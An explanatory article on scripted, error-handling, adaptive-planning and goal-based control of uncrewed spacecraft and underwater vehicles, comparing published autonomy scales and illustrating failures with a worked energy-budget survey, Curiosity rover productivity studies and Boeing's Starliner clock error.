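# Scripted, error-handling, adaptive-planning and goal-based control of uncrewed vehicles

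## What are the four forms of autonomous control?

An uncrewed vehicle (older documents say "unmanned system") is a spacecraft, rover, aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. A person can fly a hobby drone by watching it and moving a stick. Nobody can steer a rover on Mars or a submersible under sea ice from moment to moment, so people have to decide in advance what it will do or leave some decisions to software on the vehicle. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines an autonomous system as one that can reach its goals without outside control. It distinguishes autonomy from automation and artificial intelligence, although an autonomous system may use both.

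People and the vehicle can divide the decisions in four broad ways. Under scripted control, the vehicle carries out a list of commands that people wrote beforehand. Error-handling control adds stored responses to faults. Adaptive-planning control lets the vehicle rearrange, drop or add tasks from a list that people supplied. Under goal-based control, people supply only the outcomes they want, and the vehicle works out the tasks.

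Antsaklis (2020) points out in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* that a vehicle is autonomous only with respect to particular goals and uncertainties. If engineers had perfect knowledge of the vehicle and its surroundings, they could program every move in advance, and a good script would do as well as the most sophisticated planning software. The four forms of control produce different results only when something happens that people did not expect.

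### Feedback control, which every form contains

Suppose a submersible is told to hold a depth of 50 metres, and its pressure sensor reads 52 metres. The controller calculates the error of 2 metres, tilts the fins to bring the nose up, and measures the depth again a fraction of a second later. In the simplest version, the fin angle is proportional to the error, $u = K(d - d_{\text{set}})$, where $d$ is the measured depth, $d_{\text{set}}$ is the ordered depth and $K$ is a constant that engineers tune.

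This is feedback control. It's old (the first aircraft autopilot dates from 1912), and it responds continuously to the surroundings. But it doesn't determine any part of the mission, because the figure of 50 metres was set elsewhere. Antsaklis illustrates the same separation with a steel mill, where regulators hold each roller at its set speed and a higher layer picks the speeds based on the orders in hand, the maintenance schedule and which machines are free.

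*Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) describes two examples of the low layer on a spacecraft, a heater that switches on and off with a thermometer reading and a controller that keeps a telescope pointing the right way. A space telescope may be unable to point at its target and aim its antenna at Earth at the same time, and neither mechanism can choose between the two. The four forms of autonomous control are different ways of making that kind of choice.

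Some underwater vehicles use separate controllers to choose commands and to carry them out. *The Backseat Control Architecture for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles* describes this design on the Iver2, a small submersible, where an "intelligent controller" chooses the course, speed and depth and a "dynamic controller" carries them out. *Bluefin, MIT Demonstrate AUV Plug-n-Play Payload Autonomy*, in Marine Technology News, covers a similar trial with the larger Bluefin-21, in which MIT's software sent speed, heading and depth commands while the manufacturer's safety limits stayed in force. The controller that carries out the commands does the same work whether they come from a fixed list or an elaborate planner.

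(Obstacle avoidance sits awkwardly here. A rover that swerves round a rock and returns to its track is doing something close to feedback control. A rover that compares several routes and picks one is planning.)

### A survey with four sites

One small example can show how the forms differ. An underwater vehicle leaves its ship with 100 units of energy. It spends 10 going out and 10 returning, and it must still have 10 left when the crew recovers it. That last figure is a hard constraint, meaning a limit that no plan may break however much it would gain by doing so. The sums leave 100 − 10 − 10 − 10 = 70 units for the survey itself. Four sites are on offer:

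| Site | Energy cost | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

For simplicity, the order of the visits does not affect how many units each site requires. Visiting all four sites would take 75 units, 5 more than are available. The best plan is to visit A, B and C, which uses all 70 available units and earns 24 points. No other combination within the limit earns as much.

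Then a current makes the visit to site A use 45 units instead of 30, and the planners cannot be contacted. What does the vehicle do under each form of control, how many points does it earn, and does it return with its 10 units?

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Harris (2015), in *Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments*, studied long underwater missions with the same structure: the vehicle has more tasks than its battery can power, each task earns a reward, and nobody knows precisely how much energy a task will use until the vehicle has done it. Operators typically script simple back-and-forth surveys and hold back a significant share of the battery in case consumption runs high. Harris notes that this leaves part of the vehicle's capacity unused on an average mission.

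### Three questions that separate the forms

For any vehicle, it helps to ask what people supply, what the vehicle may change, and what triggers a change.

| Form of control | People supply | The vehicle may change | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Commands, each with a release time or condition | Nothing | None |
| Error-handling | A script, plus rules that pair faults with stored responses | Whether the script continues, and which stored response runs | A fault or a breached limit |
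| Adaptive-planning | Tasks, with their values and limits | The order, timing, route or subset of those tasks | Costs or conditions that differ from the plan's assumptions |
| Goal-based | Desired outcomes and limits | The tasks themselves | A gap between the desired outcome and the state the vehicle estimates |

A scripted command can be triggered by an event instead of a set time. Operators of the Spitzer Space Telescope had observations start once the telescope stopped shaking, whereas earlier practice would have been to set a fixed time with some margin. According to Amini and colleagues, this allowed one or two more observations in an hour-long window. The control was still scripted because people had written both the command and the condition that triggered it, and the telescope had no alternatives to choose from.

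With error handling, the vehicle can leave the script, but only for a response that people have stored in advance. The space industry calls this failure detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). According to ECSS (2025), the European body that writes common standards for space projects, the system detects and reports a failure, isolates it so that it doesn't spread, and in some cases restores the lost function so that the mission can continue. When that isn't enough, the craft enters safe mode, a minimal state in which it protects itself and waits for instructions. ECSS also requires the craft's configuration after such a response to be deterministic. Engineers can therefore write out the end state for each fault before launch, which is a useful way to distinguish error handling from adaptive planning.

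The same machinery can serve for good news as well as bad. When the Swift space telescope detects a gamma-ray burst, fixed rules make it turn and observe the burst with its other instruments. Amini and colleagues compare those rules to the ones in spacecraft fault protection. A burst is no fault, so Swift doesn't fit the error-handling row perfectly, but it fits the adaptive-planning row worse, because the telescope carries out a reaction that people wrote in advance. (Published scales don't all cut it this way; ECSS counts event-based operations as adaptive.)

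In adaptive planning, nobody writes out the vehicle's exact sequence of actions in advance. Harris's own method is an example. During the mission, the software estimates the probability of finishing the plan on the remaining energy. If that probability falls below the operators' chosen threshold, the software removes low-priority tasks, and if there is energy to spare, it adds tasks from the list. Other systems use a planner, which is software that searches for a set of timed actions within given limits. Goal-based control also needs a planner, but one that starts from less detailed instructions. Rajan, Py and Barreiro (2013) describe an underwater system in which people give high-level directives and the vehicle composes the plan from them onboard.

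The forms build on one another. A vehicle that plans for itself normally keeps its fault rules, and its plans still become commands to the same motors and fins. A vehicle can also switch between forms during a mission. According to *Autonomy for Space Robots* (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021), most autonomous functions in space have run only in limited windows or in situations that people had modelled carefully beforehand. For example, operators sometimes mark safe and unsafe zones from orbital images before a rover drives by itself. So "goal-based" or "scripted" describes a period of operation better than a machine.

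### Tasks or outcomes?

The line between adaptive planning and goal-based control is the hardest to draw, partly because engineers use the word "goal" for both. Harris's thesis uses it for the tasks on the list. *Providing Goal-Based Autonomy for Commanding a Spacecraft* (2008), a NASA technical brief, uses it for specific scientific observations. The program it describes takes a set of requests that may exceed the spacecraft's resources and selects the subset with the highest score. Despite the brief's title, this is adaptive planning, very nearly the same as the four-site survey.

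Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have meant something stronger by goal-based control. In the abstract of *Goal-Based Operations: An Overview* (2009), Dvorak and colleagues describe goals as statements of what operators intend that leave open how to achieve it. A year earlier, Dvorak had complained that a spacecraft given an ordinary command sequence receives the steps but not the objectives behind them.

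*Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System* (Barrett, Knight and colleagues, 2004) defines a goal as a constraint on a state variable over a period of time. For example, a goal might be to keep an instrument between 10 and 20 degrees from noon until two o'clock. The vehicle could meet this goal by using the heater, turning towards the Sun, or doing nothing if the instrument is already warm enough, whereas the command "Switch on the heater at noon" specifies a single action.

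In the survey, suppose people want to know how far a leak from a pipeline has spread. Under adaptive planning, they study the chart, pick sites A to D and assign points to each, and the vehicle then chooses among the sites. Under goal-based control, they ask the vehicle to locate the edge of the leak to within 100 metres and return with 10 units of energy. The vehicle decides where to measure, and may well choose a site that nobody listed. As a rough test, if every task in the vehicle's plan comes from a list that people supplied, the vehicle is doing adaptive planning.

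A weakness of the test is that a task at one level can be an outcome at another. "Visit site A" is a task on the survey list, but it is an outcome for the navigation software, which has to find its own turns and dives. In that sense almost every vehicle works from goals at some level. Even a goal-based vehicle can only take the kinds of action that engineers built in (dive, turn, take a sample). The test therefore has to apply at the level where people write the mission instructions, and some systems will still be borderline. NASA's taxonomy separates selecting goals, objectives and activities from ordering activities within resource limits, which is roughly the right division. But it gives the selection of science observations as an example of the first, and the test would call that adaptive planning if people had listed the observations.

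The distinction between assigning tasks and assigning an outcome still matters because it changes what people can check. They can read a task list before launch and object to anything on it. If the vehicle is given an outcome, they have to examine how it derives its tasks, which is much more work. Wilson and Aha go further in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, working on vehicles that switch goals according to what their sensors detect.

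### Why put decisions on the vehicle at all?

Distance is the obvious reason for autonomous control. Signals to the outer planets take hours, so by the time operators have received data, made a plan and sent it, the data is out of date. Contact can also be lost altogether. ECSS notes that a deep-space craft must typically continue normal operations for 10 days without contact, plus the length of the longest conjunction, when the Sun blocks the radio path to Earth. Under water, radio barely travels and sound carries little data. The missions Harris considered last months, with little or no opportunity for anyone to intervene.

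Distance and gaps in communication don't by themselves make autonomy necessary. The Galileo and Cassini probes ran unattended for up to 14 days on pre-programmed sequences, with onboard recovery from failures. A script and error handling were enough because orbital mechanics is predictable and operators could plan days or weeks ahead. Nesnas and colleagues argue that autonomy is necessary only when three conditions hold together: something changes in the vehicle or its surroundings, people can't predict the change, and the vehicle has to respond before the next contact. A rover that starts slipping on a steep slope meets all three.

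Sceptics reply that deep-space missions are rare and expensive, that the situations are too varied for a machine to reason about, and that a delay of a few hours is worth accepting to have a team of experts involved. Nesnas and colleagues, who work at JPL and favour more autonomy, call this a reasonable argument but think it rests on two assumptions: that people can predict roughly what their commands will do, and that the mission has the time, power and bandwidth to keep people in the loop. Both assumptions are weaker for missions that land. The Spirit rover got permanently stuck after breaking through a crust that nobody had expected to give way. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would have to collect samples from an unknown surface before its limited power ran out. Even on the Moon, the proposed Intrepid rover would have to operate largely by itself because communication links would be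 limited, according to a detailed study. It would cover 1,800 km in four years and place instruments hundreds of times. The case for onboard planning therefore looks strong for short or fast-moving missions on unfamiliar ground and much weaker for an orbiter.

The other pressure towards autonomy is the demand on people's time. Amini and colleagues expect ground stations and operations centres to become the bottleneck as the number of spacecraft grows, and the satellite company Planet already schedules its fleet automatically. At sea, a researcher in the Bluefin trial told Marine Technology News that having one person run several vehicles could cut costs significantly, and MIT News reported in 2015 that onboard planning could shrink the teams that research cruises need. These savings are mostly expected rather than measured. Nesnas and colleagues concede that autonomous operations would cost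 more at first, but they cite a study in which a rover given the intent of a campaign, instead of a sequence of activities, completed it in 80% fewer Martian days.

Uncertainty about how the vehicle will behave also discourages operators from using adaptive mission planning. When Brito and colleagues asked experts on underwater vehicles in 2012 why they hadn't adopted it more widely, this was the largest concern, at 39.7%. Harris designed her method to address that concern. It edits the plan that the operators agreed before launch instead of making a new one, so the vehicle is more likely to do something they would recognise.

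## How do the four forms match the published autonomy scales?

No published standard appears to use these four names as a set. The nearest match is the European standard *Space segment operability* (ECSS, 2025), which has four levels for how a spacecraft carries out its routine mission. They run from E1, where people on the ground control the craft in real time, to E4, where the craft replans its mission onboard to meet goals.

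Three other scales, all for spacecraft, use numbered levels. Marshall's *Goals for Air Force Autonomous Spacecraft* (1981) set out levels 0 to 10 for satellites that the US Air Force planned to launch in the late 1980s. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* has a different scale of 0 to 10 for NASA's space missions, and Baker and Phillips's *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) proposes 0 to 5. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) sorts vehicles into three unnumbered types: scripted, supervised and intelligent.

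| Form of control | ECSS | Marshall | Bajwa | Baker and Phillips | National Research Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | E2 and much of E3 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 0 to 2 | Scripted |
| Error-handling | No level | 3 and 5 | 3 | 0 for safe mode | No type |
| Adaptive-planning | Between E3 and E4 | 6 and 7 | 4 | 4 | Supervised or intelligent |
| Goal-based | E4 | 9 and 10 | None for a single vehicle | 4 or 5 | Intelligent |

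These matches are approximate. In several cells the best answer is "none" or "between two levels", mostly because the scales measure different things.

### The European levels, E1 to E4

At E1 the craft stores commands only for safety purposes. At E2 it stores the whole pre-planned mission and releases the commands itself, which is almost exactly scripted control.

E3 is harder to place. ECSS calls it adaptive and lists two functions under it. One is event-based operation, in which an onboard event triggers a command. The other is the onboard control procedure, a small program that operators load and control from the ground. It can read the craft's engineering data and send any command the operators could send. Neither function needs a planner, and much of E3 is still scripted control.

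In the underwater survey, a procedure with the line "if site A takes more than 35 units, skip site C" is a script with a branch, which puts it at E3. A vehicle that compares all the remaining combinations of sites and picks the best does more than E3 describes, so it has to go in E4, "goal-oriented mission re-planning". But E4 would also have to cover a vehicle that was asked to find the edge of the leak and chose sites nobody had listed. The European scale therefore separates timed commands from event-triggered ones, which matters little here, but puts choosing among tasks at the same level as working out the tasks, even though that difference matters a great deal.

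ECSS also gives less detail on E4 than on the lower levels. For those levels, it refers readers to specific requirements on schedules, procedures and event-triggered actions, but it gives no such reference for E4's goal-oriented replanning. An agency that orders an E4 spacecraft must therefore write most of the requirements itself.

The same four levels appear in ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), and the October 2025 revision changed only one term in them. The 2008 edition describes the commands stored at E2 as time-tagged, while the 2025 edition calls them "deferred commands", which the craft releases at a later time or position. A satellite that switches on a camera when it reaches a certain point in its orbit now clearly fits E2, which brings the level a little closer to the full range of scripted control.

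The larger change concerns faults. In 2008 ECSS graded fault management separately, with two levels of its own:

- **F1:** the craft identifies and reports a failure, isolates the failed equipment and puts itself in a safe state.
- **F2:** the craft does all of that, then reconfigures itself and resumes the mission.

The 2025 edition has no F levels. It keeps a long set of fault-management requirements but doesn't grade them, and how far a craft must recover by itself depends on the mission. The change log lists the main revisions without mentioning this one, so the reason is unclear. (The 2008 edition printed the caption "Mission execution autonomy levels" over the routine-operations table, the data-storage table and the fault table alike, which can't have helped.)

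Both editions put error handling on a separate axis from the E levels, not between E2 and E3. An engineer therefore cannot predict from a craft's E level what it will do when a sensor fails. On the 2008 scale, the Galileo probe, with its pre-programmed sequences and onboard recovery, would have been roughly E2 and F2. A craft that could replan its mission but only shut itself down after a failure would have been E4 and F1.

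It is fair to criticize any list that presents scripted, error-handling, adaptive-planning and goal-based control as successive steps. Error handling still belongs in the comparison, because a script with fault rules behaves very differently from one without them.

### Scales that put faults on the ladder

Marshall's 11-level scale, written at JPL, does include error handling as a step, and its order matches that of the four forms more closely than any other scale's. Each level includes everything in the level below. At level 1 a satellite carries out a stored sequence of commands at set times. At level 3 it can detect faults on a list and enter a "safe-hold" state. At level 5 it can keep working through faults that engineers specified beforehand, using spare equipment where it has any. At level 6 it can generate and check command sequences onboard. At level 9 it deduces its own tasks from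 changes that people anticipated, and at level 10 it can also do so from unanticipated changes.

The levels don't quite follow the order of the four forms. Level 4 adds stored sequences that mission events can trigger, so scripted control appears again one level above safe-hold. Level 8 is the ability to operate successfully despite hidden design errors, which matches none of the four forms.

A cumulative scale also can't classify some possible vehicles. A satellite must reach level 5 before level 6, so no level describes one that plans well but recovers badly from faults. The Air Force put fault tolerance before planning because its first priority was for satellites to survive onboard failures, its second was for them to survive attack, and it wanted them to run unattended for about six months. An oceanographer with a survey deadline might reasonably order the levels differently.

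The Air Force's later "autonomous control levels" grade a vehicle separately on observing, orienting itself, deciding and acting, according to the National Research Council. Baker and Phillips describe 11 such levels for uncrewed aircraft, proposed by Bruce Clough of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Bajwa's table from NASA's Ames Research Center has the same layout, with 11 levels and four columns, but Bajwa based it on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

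The lower half of Bajwa's table matches the first three forms well. A level 1 spacecraft carries out a pre-planned mission without deviating from it. Level 2 adds health monitoring, but any replanning happens on the ground. At level 3, "scripted response to failures", the craft checks whether it is still fit for the mission and enters safe mode if necessary. Level 4 is the "fault-adaptive vehicle", which compensates for control failures, plans its own trajectory and manages its own resources. The survey vehicle that drops a site to save its battery belongs roughly at level 4.

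Every row above level 4 involves other vehicles, so no row fits goal-based control of a single vehicle. Level 5 covers coordinating with other vehicles and avoiding collisions, and by level 10 a fleet accomplishes all its goals together. A lone submersible looking for the edge of a leak plans its own tasks, which the table lists under "decide" at level 7. But the neighbouring column at that level requires it to estimate the trajectories of other vehicles, and there are none.

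Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, make a similar complaint about Clough's levels. Putting single vehicles and groups in one sequence implies that each vehicle must be highly capable by itself before it can join a group. They call this "overly restrictive" because some satellites in a cluster can do a useful job with very little autonomy. They prefer to grade the group separately, using the same six levels they apply to one spacecraft.

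Those six levels treat faults in a third way, with error handling at the bottom and fault plans that the craft devises itself halfway up. Safe mode is at level 0 because Baker and Phillips regard it as part of any basic spacecraft. At level 2 the craft can forecast risks and plan responses, but it has to submit its plans to the ground. At level 3 it can act on them without approval. The upper levels separate adaptive planning from goal-based control only loosely. At level 4 the craft develops and carries out courses of action for the whole mission, which could mean choosing from a list of tasks or working from outcomes. At level 5 it also develops its own "mission parameters", which may go beyond goal-based control, where people still set the goals.

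### Human involvement is a different quantity

Level 3 on that scale differs from level 2 mainly in who has to approve a fault plan, so the scale also includes a second kind of measurement.

In a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can share control. It runs from a person who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person. In between, the computer may suggest an action, carry it out if the person agrees, or carry it out unless the person objects in time. The uncrewed combat aircraft programme that the National Research Council reviewed had a shorter, four-level version: manual operation, management by consent, management by exception and full autonomy.

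Suppose the survey vehicle can exchange short messages with its ship. After the visit to site A uses a lot of the vehicle's resources, its software calculates which of the remaining sites to visit. Under management by consent, the vehicle sends the new plan to the ship and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the ship cancels the plan in time. Both arrangements could use the same planner and list of sites and produce the same plan, differing only in whether the vehicle needs the ship's approval to proceed.

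When a vehicle follows a fixed script without a communications link, nobody can approve its actions during the mission, but the vehicle makes no decisions either. Human involvement during the mission can therefore be zero under both the simplest and the most elaborate forms of control, so a scale of involvement can't put the four forms in order.

The National Research Council's scheme, which divides systems into scripted, supervised and intelligent types, has the same problem. Its examples of scripted systems are smart bombs and guided weapons, which have no contact with people after release. Supervised systems automate some of the planning and sensing but rely on people, through a communications link, to make decisions and diagnose problems. Intelligent systems take over those human tasks. The types are useful descriptions, but they don't form an ordered scale, because moving from scripted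 to supervised adds both human involvement and software capability. Only the name "scripted" carries over directly to the four forms.

Newman (2020) takes the emphasis on human involvement to its limit in *Coming to Terms*, an opinion piece in the vertical-flight magazine Vertiflite. Newman argues that for any one task a machine is either supervised or not, so automation has levels but autonomy doesn't. A developer builds the automation, and the user grants autonomy by choosing not to supervise. The same drone might fly a simple transit unsupervised but need supervision in bad weather.

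Newman has a point about everyday usage, but the argument makes every uncrewed vehicle out of contact equally autonomous. A submersible that repeats the same back-and-forth track under the ice and one that searches for a leak by itself would both count as fully autonomous, so we could no longer use the word to distinguish them.

### Can one number describe a vehicle?

The scales disagree most visibly in the middle. An engineer who reads only that a vehicle is at "level 3" could understand any of the following:

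| Scale | What a vehicle does at level 3 |
|---|---|
| ECSS (E3) | Responds to events and runs stored procedures |
| Marshall | Senses listed faults and enters a safe state |
| Bajwa | Responds to failures from a script |
| Baker and Phillips | Acts on its own fault plans without approval |
| Combat aircraft programme, in the National Research Council's review | Acts when there is too little time for an operator to step in |
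| US Army ground vehicles, in the same review | Follows a path that someone else planned, with an operator's help |

The National Research Council concluded in 2005 that no single number could describe a vehicle's autonomy completely. Its main reason was that a mission consists of many activities, and a vehicle may need a different amount of human help with each. For example, a drone can land by itself while a person studies every image it sends back. The drone's rating depends on which activity the scale's designers had in mind. The Army's scale, for instance, is largely about driving over rough ground.

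The Council proposed replacing the single number with two. The first is the degree of autonomy, roughly the share of the work the vehicle does without human intervention. The second is the complexity of the mission. A thermostat is 100% autonomous at a trivial task, while a crewed fighter aircraft flies very complex missions with only a little automation, such as an autopilot. When the Council plotted real drones and submersibles on these two axes, many fell close to a diagonal line. The Council inferred that designers were unknowingly treating autonomy and complexity as one thing, and so overlooking designs away from the line. This is plausible, but the plot is weak evidence because the Council estimated the positions itself and used only three grades of complexity.

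The Council then weakened its own case a little by multiplying the two quantities to compare vehicles and putting the result on a scale of 1 to 10. Multiplication brings back the original problem. If the thermostat has an autonomy of 1 and a complexity of 0.1, and the fighter has an autonomy of 0.1 and a complexity of 1, both products are 0.1, so the two get the same score.

NIST's framework has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Government staff and contractors settled on these in 17 workshops, whose results are reported in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007). Each axis has its own set of measurements, and a weighted average of those gives its score. Huang, Messina and Albus use a washing machine to explain why independence isn't enough, since it needs no help during a wash but nobody would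 call it highly autonomous for that reason. The group originally called its central concept "levels of autonomy" and later gave it the more accurate name "contextual autonomous capability".

Huang and colleagues allow users to average the three scores into one, but think the result would probably be too simple to convey what a vehicle can do. They give three sets of scores for mission, environment and independence, in that order: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). Each adds up to 15. The second could describe a vehicle doing simple work almost unaided, and the third a vehicle doing difficult work in easy surroundings. They leave open whether the shared total means anything.

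Even the independence axis combines what people supply before a mission with how much they do during it. In its summary table, scores from 1 to 3 are for vehicles that receive waypoints from people and need their attention 66% to 95% of the time, while scores from 7 to 9 are for vehicles that receive strategic goals and need attention 6% to 35% of the time. The two measures can suggest different scores for a vehicle that is out of contact. The scripted submersible under the ice receives waypoints, which suggests a score of 3 at most, but it needs no attention, which suggests a 10.

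In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the defence department, went further and recommended that the department stop debating how to define levels of autonomy and adopt a different framework.

Engineers still publish levels of autonomy for practical reasons. Marshall wanted a rough way to communicate about autonomy, assess existing satellites and estimate what each further step would cost. Huang and colleagues report that military users had struggled for years to find a common way of stating their requirements, and that senior decision-makers needed something simple. Baker and Phillips intend their six levels for lawmakers, officials and the public, and modelled them on the levels for cars and aircraft. They say that they regard autonomy as a continuous scale and are leaving complexity out for now.

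These are aims rather than measured benefits, but they're sensible, and they conflict with the objection less than they seem to. A minister who asks whether a satellite can look after itself doesn't need three axes, but someone who has to accept or reject the satellite needs more than a single number. Marshall's own document sets level 5 as the target, and the contract depends on the detailed requirements under that heading. The satellite must run for 60 days without any loss of performance and for six months within agreed limits. It must also recover from listed faults that occur one after another, as long as it has spare parts to switch to.

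A buyer of the survey vehicle could also write one of those sentences, such as "The vehicle must return with 10 units of energy even if one site takes 50% more energy than planned." Engineers can test that requirement regardless of the autonomy level assigned to the vehicle.

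## How does a scripted vehicle work, and how does it fail?

A scripted vehicle needs a clock, a stored list of commands with time tags, and a small program to run them. The program waits until the clock reaches the first tag, sends that command to the equipment, and moves on to the next one.

*Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, gives the example of a spacecraft that has to turn. One command switches on a thruster on day 13 at 12:05:27.2, and the next switches it off at 12:05:29.5. The commands don't specify the direction the craft should end up facing. Engineers worked out beforehand that 2.3 seconds of thrust would turn it the right amount from the direction they expected it to be facing. If the craft has drifted from that direction, or already faces the right way, the thruster still fires for 2.3 seconds.

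People on the ground therefore make almost all the decisions. Scientists want observations, engineers want to keep the craft healthy, and both need the same power, time and pointing. Planners use software to merge both sets of requests into one timed sequence, as Amini and colleagues describe, and then transmit it to the craft.

### Commands that wait for a condition

Some delays are hard to predict. A space telescope shakes slightly after it turns to a new target, and it has to settle before it can take a sharp image. Suppose settling takes 2 to 6 minutes, with an average of 4, and each observation takes 4 minutes. A time-tagged script has to allow 6 minutes for settling every time, so each target takes 10 minutes and the telescope observes six an hour. A conditional sequence starts each observation as soon as the telescope is steady. Each target then takes 8 minutes on average, which is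 short enough to observe seven an hour.

The Spitzer telescope gained its one or two extra observations an hour in this way. Its operators used Virtual Machine Language, a language for command sequences that can test a condition as well as read a clock. The Dawn and Juno probes used it too. Amini and colleagues also relay the Spitzer team's report that overfilled memory sent the telescope into safe mode less often. Both results come from the mission's account of its own methods, but the first is easy to believe, since always waiting for the slowest case is bound to waste some minutes.

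The Spitzer team could have automated more in this way, but it could not quickly and effectively model on the ground how the telescope would behave. With a purely time-tagged list, operators know what a telescope should be doing at any given minute. Each condition added to the list makes this less certain, because the start of every later observation then depends on how long the earlier ones took.

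### The survey under a script

In the underwater survey, the script sends the vehicle to sites A, B and C and then back to the ship. Because of the current, site A takes 45 units instead of 30.

| After | Energy left, as planned | Energy left, with the current |
|---|---|---|
| Journey out | 90 | 90 |
| Site A | 60 | 45 |
| Site B | 40 | 25 |
| Site C | 20 | 5 |
| Journey back | 10 | None: the battery runs out on the way |

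The vehicle finishes at site C with 5 units and needs 10 to get back, so the crew loses it. It has collected measurements worth 24 points, and if they are all stored onboard, the survey earns no points.

After site B, the vehicle still had 25 units, so it could have returned home with 15 to spare and finished with 18 points. Its battery meter may have shown the shortfall as soon as the vehicle left site A, but the script had no instruction to check it.

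A conditional script can handle this case with the instruction "if site A takes more than 35 units, skip site C". When the current hits site A, the vehicle skips site C and comes home with 18 points. But suppose the current hits site B instead, so that site B takes 35 units rather than 20. Site A still takes the usual 30, so the condition is false and the vehicle goes on to site C. It again has 5 units left for a journey that takes 10.

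People can add conditions for sites B and C. If visiting each of the three sites can use either the normal amount of resources or too much, there are already eight cases to check. Each branch covers a problem somebody thought of and makes the script a little harder to read.

### Why people still use scripts

The main strength of a script is that people know in advance what the vehicle will do. They can read the list, run it in a simulator before launch and argue about any line in it. In the survey, nobody knew how much site A would take, but they could work out how the script would respond to any given amount. A reviewer who asked "what if site A takes 45?" could have calculated by hand that the vehicle would be lost.

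Scripted control works very well where the surroundings are predictable, as they were for the Galileo and Cassini probes. Even Freed and colleagues, who favour more advanced automation, accept that scripts suit a probe cruising through deep space. They consider scripts much less suitable around people, complex machinery and changeable natural conditions.

A script is easy to review but not necessarily quick to produce. For *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), a team at JPL interviewed people who operate NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. Some of them said that writing and validating commands limited how much the rover could do.

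### Margin that nobody uses

The obvious way to protect against a site that takes more energy than expected is to plan for one. The buyer in the previous section required the survey vehicle to return with 10 units even if one site takes 50% more energy than planned. A script that visits A, B and D meets this requirement. These sites normally take 55 units in total, and the worst single overrun, at A, raises that to 70. The script earns 23 points, only one fewer than the best plan, but on a calm day the vehicle returns with 15 units it did not need.

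That precaution sacrifices little, but it only covers an overrun at one site. If the current affects every site, A, B and D take 82.5 units and the crew loses the vehicle again. To guard against a 50% overrun everywhere, planners have to choose B, C and D, which would then take 67.5 units. This script earns 19 points and, on a calm day, leaves 25 units unused, over a third of the survey's allowance.

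Curiosity has the same difficulty with time. In *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) examined the plans and telemetry from three of its campaigns, covering 67 Martian days. The rover's planners divide its day into blocks, such as science before a drive, the drive itself and photographs afterwards, and a master sequence keeps each block to its scheduled time. How long a block takes depends on the light, the scene and the ground, so planners add margin to each one. They also reserve time for a cleanup that makes sure everything has finished before the next block starts. Activities usually needed neither the margin nor the cleanup time, so the rover had "significant idle time".

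Curiosity's activities took 28% less time than predicted on average, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020). At that rate, an activity that planners expect to take 60 minutes takes about 43. If they also add 15 minutes of margin, the next block starts at minute 75 and the rover waits for 32 minutes. With fixed start times, later blocks can't use the saved time. The margins therefore add up over the day, although every block is unlikely to overrun.

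Heating adds to the waste, because motors and instruments on Mars have to warm up before use and planners allow for a slow warm-up. According to *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, a set of JPL slides by Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), Curiosity's telemetry showed idle time from this caution too. Planners are especially cautious with long command sequences because the rover's later condition is harder to predict (*Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy*, 2018).

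Gaines and colleagues estimated that Curiosity's unused energy and unproductive waking time would have supported another 72, 62 and 69 hours of work in the three campaigns, or between two and a half and four hours per Martian day.

Margin explains only some of those hours. The largest factor in the study was probably the rover's dependence on people for decisions. On 41% of the mission's days, the evening data reached Earth too late for the team to write new commands by the next Martian morning. The team then avoided driving the rover on the day in between, because a drive would have made the data out of date before anyone could use it. Plans that covered several days also contained less work per day, because the team had limited time to write and check commands. The rover's computer had 15% less to do each day in three-day plans than in one-day plans.

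The figures are estimates from a team that wanted to design software to recover the lost time, and the three campaigns didn't include any rock sampling. But the direction of the result seems right. Perseverance, Curiosity's successor, also worked to predetermined times until an onboard planner took over in October 2023. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports much less idle time since then, and *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain of over 10% in scientific productivity.

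### Acting on a false assumption

Unused margin in a script wastes the vehicle's time, but a false assumption can make the whole mission fail, because the script keeps running regardless.

Mild failures are routine on Mars. During one of the three campaigns, Curiosity's ChemCam instrument, which fires a laser at rocks to analyse them, missed its targets several times. The team also had to retake some photographs because of the lighting. Gaines and colleagues list both problems among the reasons for repeated work. The rover had carried out its commands, and people discovered the problems only when the data arrived on Earth.

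A much more expensive case began on 20 December 2019, when Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. Starliner timed its actions by a mission clock that was supposed to count from launch, and it set this clock by reading the time from its Atlas V rocket. In February 2020, NASA reported in the first findings of its joint investigation with Boeing that the software had taken the reading too early, nearly 11 hours before launch, so the clock was wrong by about that much during the flight.

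Shortly after separating from the rocket, the capsule should have fired its engines to reach a stable orbit. Because its clock was wrong, the software skipped ahead to a later phase of the flight. The capsule missed the engine burn and used a lot of propellant holding its direction precisely. Controllers tried to step in, but an intermittent radio link hampered them. They got Starliner into a stable orbit, but by then it had too little propellant left to reach the station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

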